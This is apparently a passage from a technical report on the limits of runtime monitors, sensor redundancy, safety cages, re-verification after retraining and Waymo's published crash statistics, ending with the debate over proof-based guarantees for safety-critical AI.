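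### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor, such as the one in SMIRK, checks each input while the system is operating and raises a warning if the input looks unlike the training data. A common design uses a second network that compresses and reconstructs each image. This network is trained only on familiar images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

In 2018, Liang, Li and Srikant tested monitors on small photographs, some from a collection the network had never seen. They set each monitor to accept 95% of the familiar pictures. In one experiment, a simple monitor based on the network's confidence accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar pictures, while their improved method, ODIN, accepted 4.3%.

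Even ODIN's result would not be good enough for a car. Rejecting 5% of familiar images means a false alarm every two seconds at ten frames a second. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the monitor could reject at most one familiar frame in 36,000, and it would then accept many more unfamiliar ones. Newer methods do better on such pictures, but they all detect unfamiliar images, which are not always the ones a network gets wrong. The monitor may accept an image of a pedestrian in a dark coat on an ordinary street as familiar even though the detector misses the pedestrian.

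The car also needs to respond safely to a warning. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, the software can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and the vehicle can then switch to a safe state. Stopping may be safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a freeway. Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer.

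Security software can send unfamiliar files to an analyst. If a company checks 100,000 harmless files a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would give its analysts 5,000 files to examine. Attackers can also make malware look familiar by adding content from ordinary programs.

### A second sensor and a simpler check

Suppose a radar misses one pedestrian in 100 and a camera network misses seven, and the misses are independent. If the car brakes when either detects a pedestrian, it misses only 7 in 10,000. If it brakes only when both do, it misses about 8 in 100, which is worse than either alone. SMIRK requires both, which reduces false alarms, but the second sensor then provides no protection against missed pedestrians. Even when either sensor can trigger the brakes, both can miss a child hidden behind a parked van.

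In their 2019 review, Borg and colleagues recommended safety cages, in which a simpler program limits what the network can make the vehicle do. For example, the program could brake for any object in the car's path within stopping distance, however the network labels it. Engineers can prove that ordinary code follows this rule, and it would have avoided the problem in the Uber crash, where the object's label kept changing. However, the rule works only if a sensor reports the object, and it may also make the car brake for the shadow or reflection of an overpass. Uber's car already had a simpler fallback, Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off.

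### Behaviour, allow lists and staged updates

Behavioural detection classifies a program by what it does when it runs, such as encrypting hundreds of documents in a minute. It can catch packed malware, which a monotone classifier may miss, but some harm may occur before detection. If ransomware encrypts 50 files a second and the detector needs four seconds to recognise it, the user loses 200 files unless they are backed up. Some malware also waits for days before acting or stays inactive when it detects a test environment.

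An allow list blocks every program that nobody has approved. This works well for a hospital scanner that always runs the same few programs, but badly for a programmer who creates new ones every day. It also fails when an approved program is malicious. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in signed updates from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

Staged updates limit the harm from a company's own mistakes. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected computers first and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. But staging also makes the other 99% wait two hours for protection against new malware.

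Releasing a system in stages does little to catch rare failures. In autumn 2025, police cited Waymo's cars for passing school buses about once every 1.2 million miles, and the fleet drove two million miles a week. A trial on 1% of the fleet would have covered 20,000 miles a week, so Waymo could have expected one citation about every 60 weeks.

### Renewing a proof after retraining

A proof applies to one exact set of weights. Retraining usually changes most of them, and the new network may fail properties that the old one satisfied, so the developer has to run the verifier again even if the test score stays the same.

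Verification time varies widely. The small malware networks that Robinette and colleagues verified took about a second or less per file, so a company could recheck 10,000 files in under three hours on one machine. In Ladner and colleagues' test of 60,000 image properties, about 3,000 runs reached the 1,000-second limit. Those runs alone would take about 35 days on one machine, or about eight hours on 100. Ugare and colleagues showed in 2023 that a verifier can save time by reusing the case splits from an earlier proof. After small changes to the weights, such as quantisation, this made verifying image classifiers about 2.4 times as fast on average. A fully retrained network may have too little in common with the old one to benefit as much.

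Renewing a monotone detector's guarantee after retraining can take very little computation, because a program only has to confirm that the relevant weights are not negative. Detectors that use random deletion or chunk voting calculate a new guarantee for each file anyway. Quick renewal is useful because antivirus companies often send out new detection data several times a day, though they usually replace the network less often. A retrained detector may still miss a file that the old one caught, and the new guarantee does not cover that file.

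Driving software changes less often, but its proofs can take much more computing. Waymo released the software that caused its school-bus problem in August 2025 and had updated the whole affected fleet by mid-November. The closed-loop analysis by Geng and colleagues took nearly nine days of computing to cover five seconds of driving by a model car, and also needed 2,000 runs to choose regions and calculate error bounds. A retrained network would need new runs too, because its errors would differ.

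A developer can avoid some of this by updating only the software around the verified network. The proof about the network then still holds, but the developer has to check the whole system again. Waymo's school-bus failure, for example, came from an old rule that worked badly with a new prediction method.

### What the driverless miles show

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those expected from human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it published. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the human figure.

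| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

In its September announcement, Waymo called the data "unequivocal", which is close to fair for injury crashes on city streets. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but the reduction would be about 74% even without this correction. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on three crashes, and Waymo leaves a case's severity as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time.

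Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did an independent analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the crash reports and kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The judgements about which crashes to keep are subjective, and the mileage still comes from Waymo because companies do not have to report it.

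Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often. The interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the data do not yet show a clear advantage in these crashes, which are the kind that unnecessary braking would cause. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which partly explains why fewer people were hurt.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion. The human drivers in the study were involved in one per 45 million miles, a rate that is higher than deaths per mile because it counts every driver involved. At that rate, human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and a one-in-three chance of having none, so Waymo's record of none is only weak evidence of a lower rate.

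At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate count of its fatal crashes, but there can be at most three, unless some of the crashes of unknown severity were fatal. *Data* mentions one death in the federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A fleet no safer than these human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and one or none about 2% of the time. The evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer is therefore weak if it had three fatal crashes and fairly strong if it had only one. The human rate also comes from earlier years and partly different streets.

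Both comparisons exclude freeways, where Waymo paused its service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*. They also use average human drivers as the baseline, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas the UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. A fleet could do much better than average and still fall short of the UN standard.

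### The dispute over what proof is worth

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of safety-critical AI should aim for proofs based on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Their co-author Clark Barrett helped develop the verifiers Reluplex and Marabou. In their view, only a proof covers untested cases, and better world models will let proofs cover more. The steering study by Ghalan and colleagues supports the first point, because their calculations found excessive steering errors in partial fog that a test in full fog would have missed.

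Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the road produces too many kinds of rare surprise for developers to find and fix one at a time. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and each occurs once in a billion miles. A car then meets one every 100,000 miles, and fixing 100 kinds leaves 99% of the risk. Koopman concluded that cars must be able to recognise a surprise and stay safe. Andrew Dickson argued more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns a model, and that models of the physical world are too incomplete to support strong guarantees.

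Supporters of proof can reply that rare surprises are an even greater problem for testing. A proof that the car brakes for any object in its path covers thousands of surprises without anyone having to list them. Critics can answer that the car must first detect the object, which depends on the unproved perception network. Their best example is the Cruise crash, where the software misdescribed what had happened, so the car could still drag a person while following a plan that was correct for that description.

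Supporters can also accept that every model will sometimes be wrong, and propose a monitor that switches the car to a safe state when observations no longer fit the model. Safety then depends on the monitor, which also misses some problems and raises false alarms, and on whether a safe state exists at that moment.

The critics have the stronger case on perception, because nobody can yet describe the relevant images. But their argument does not justify neglecting proofs about braking rules, memory safety or monotone classifiers, where engineers can state the property exactly and often check it with little effort. To divide its budget between proof and testing, a company would need to know how many of its failures after release violated a property it could have proved. Public reports often do not show whether a failure did so, as with Waymo's failures at freeway roadworks.
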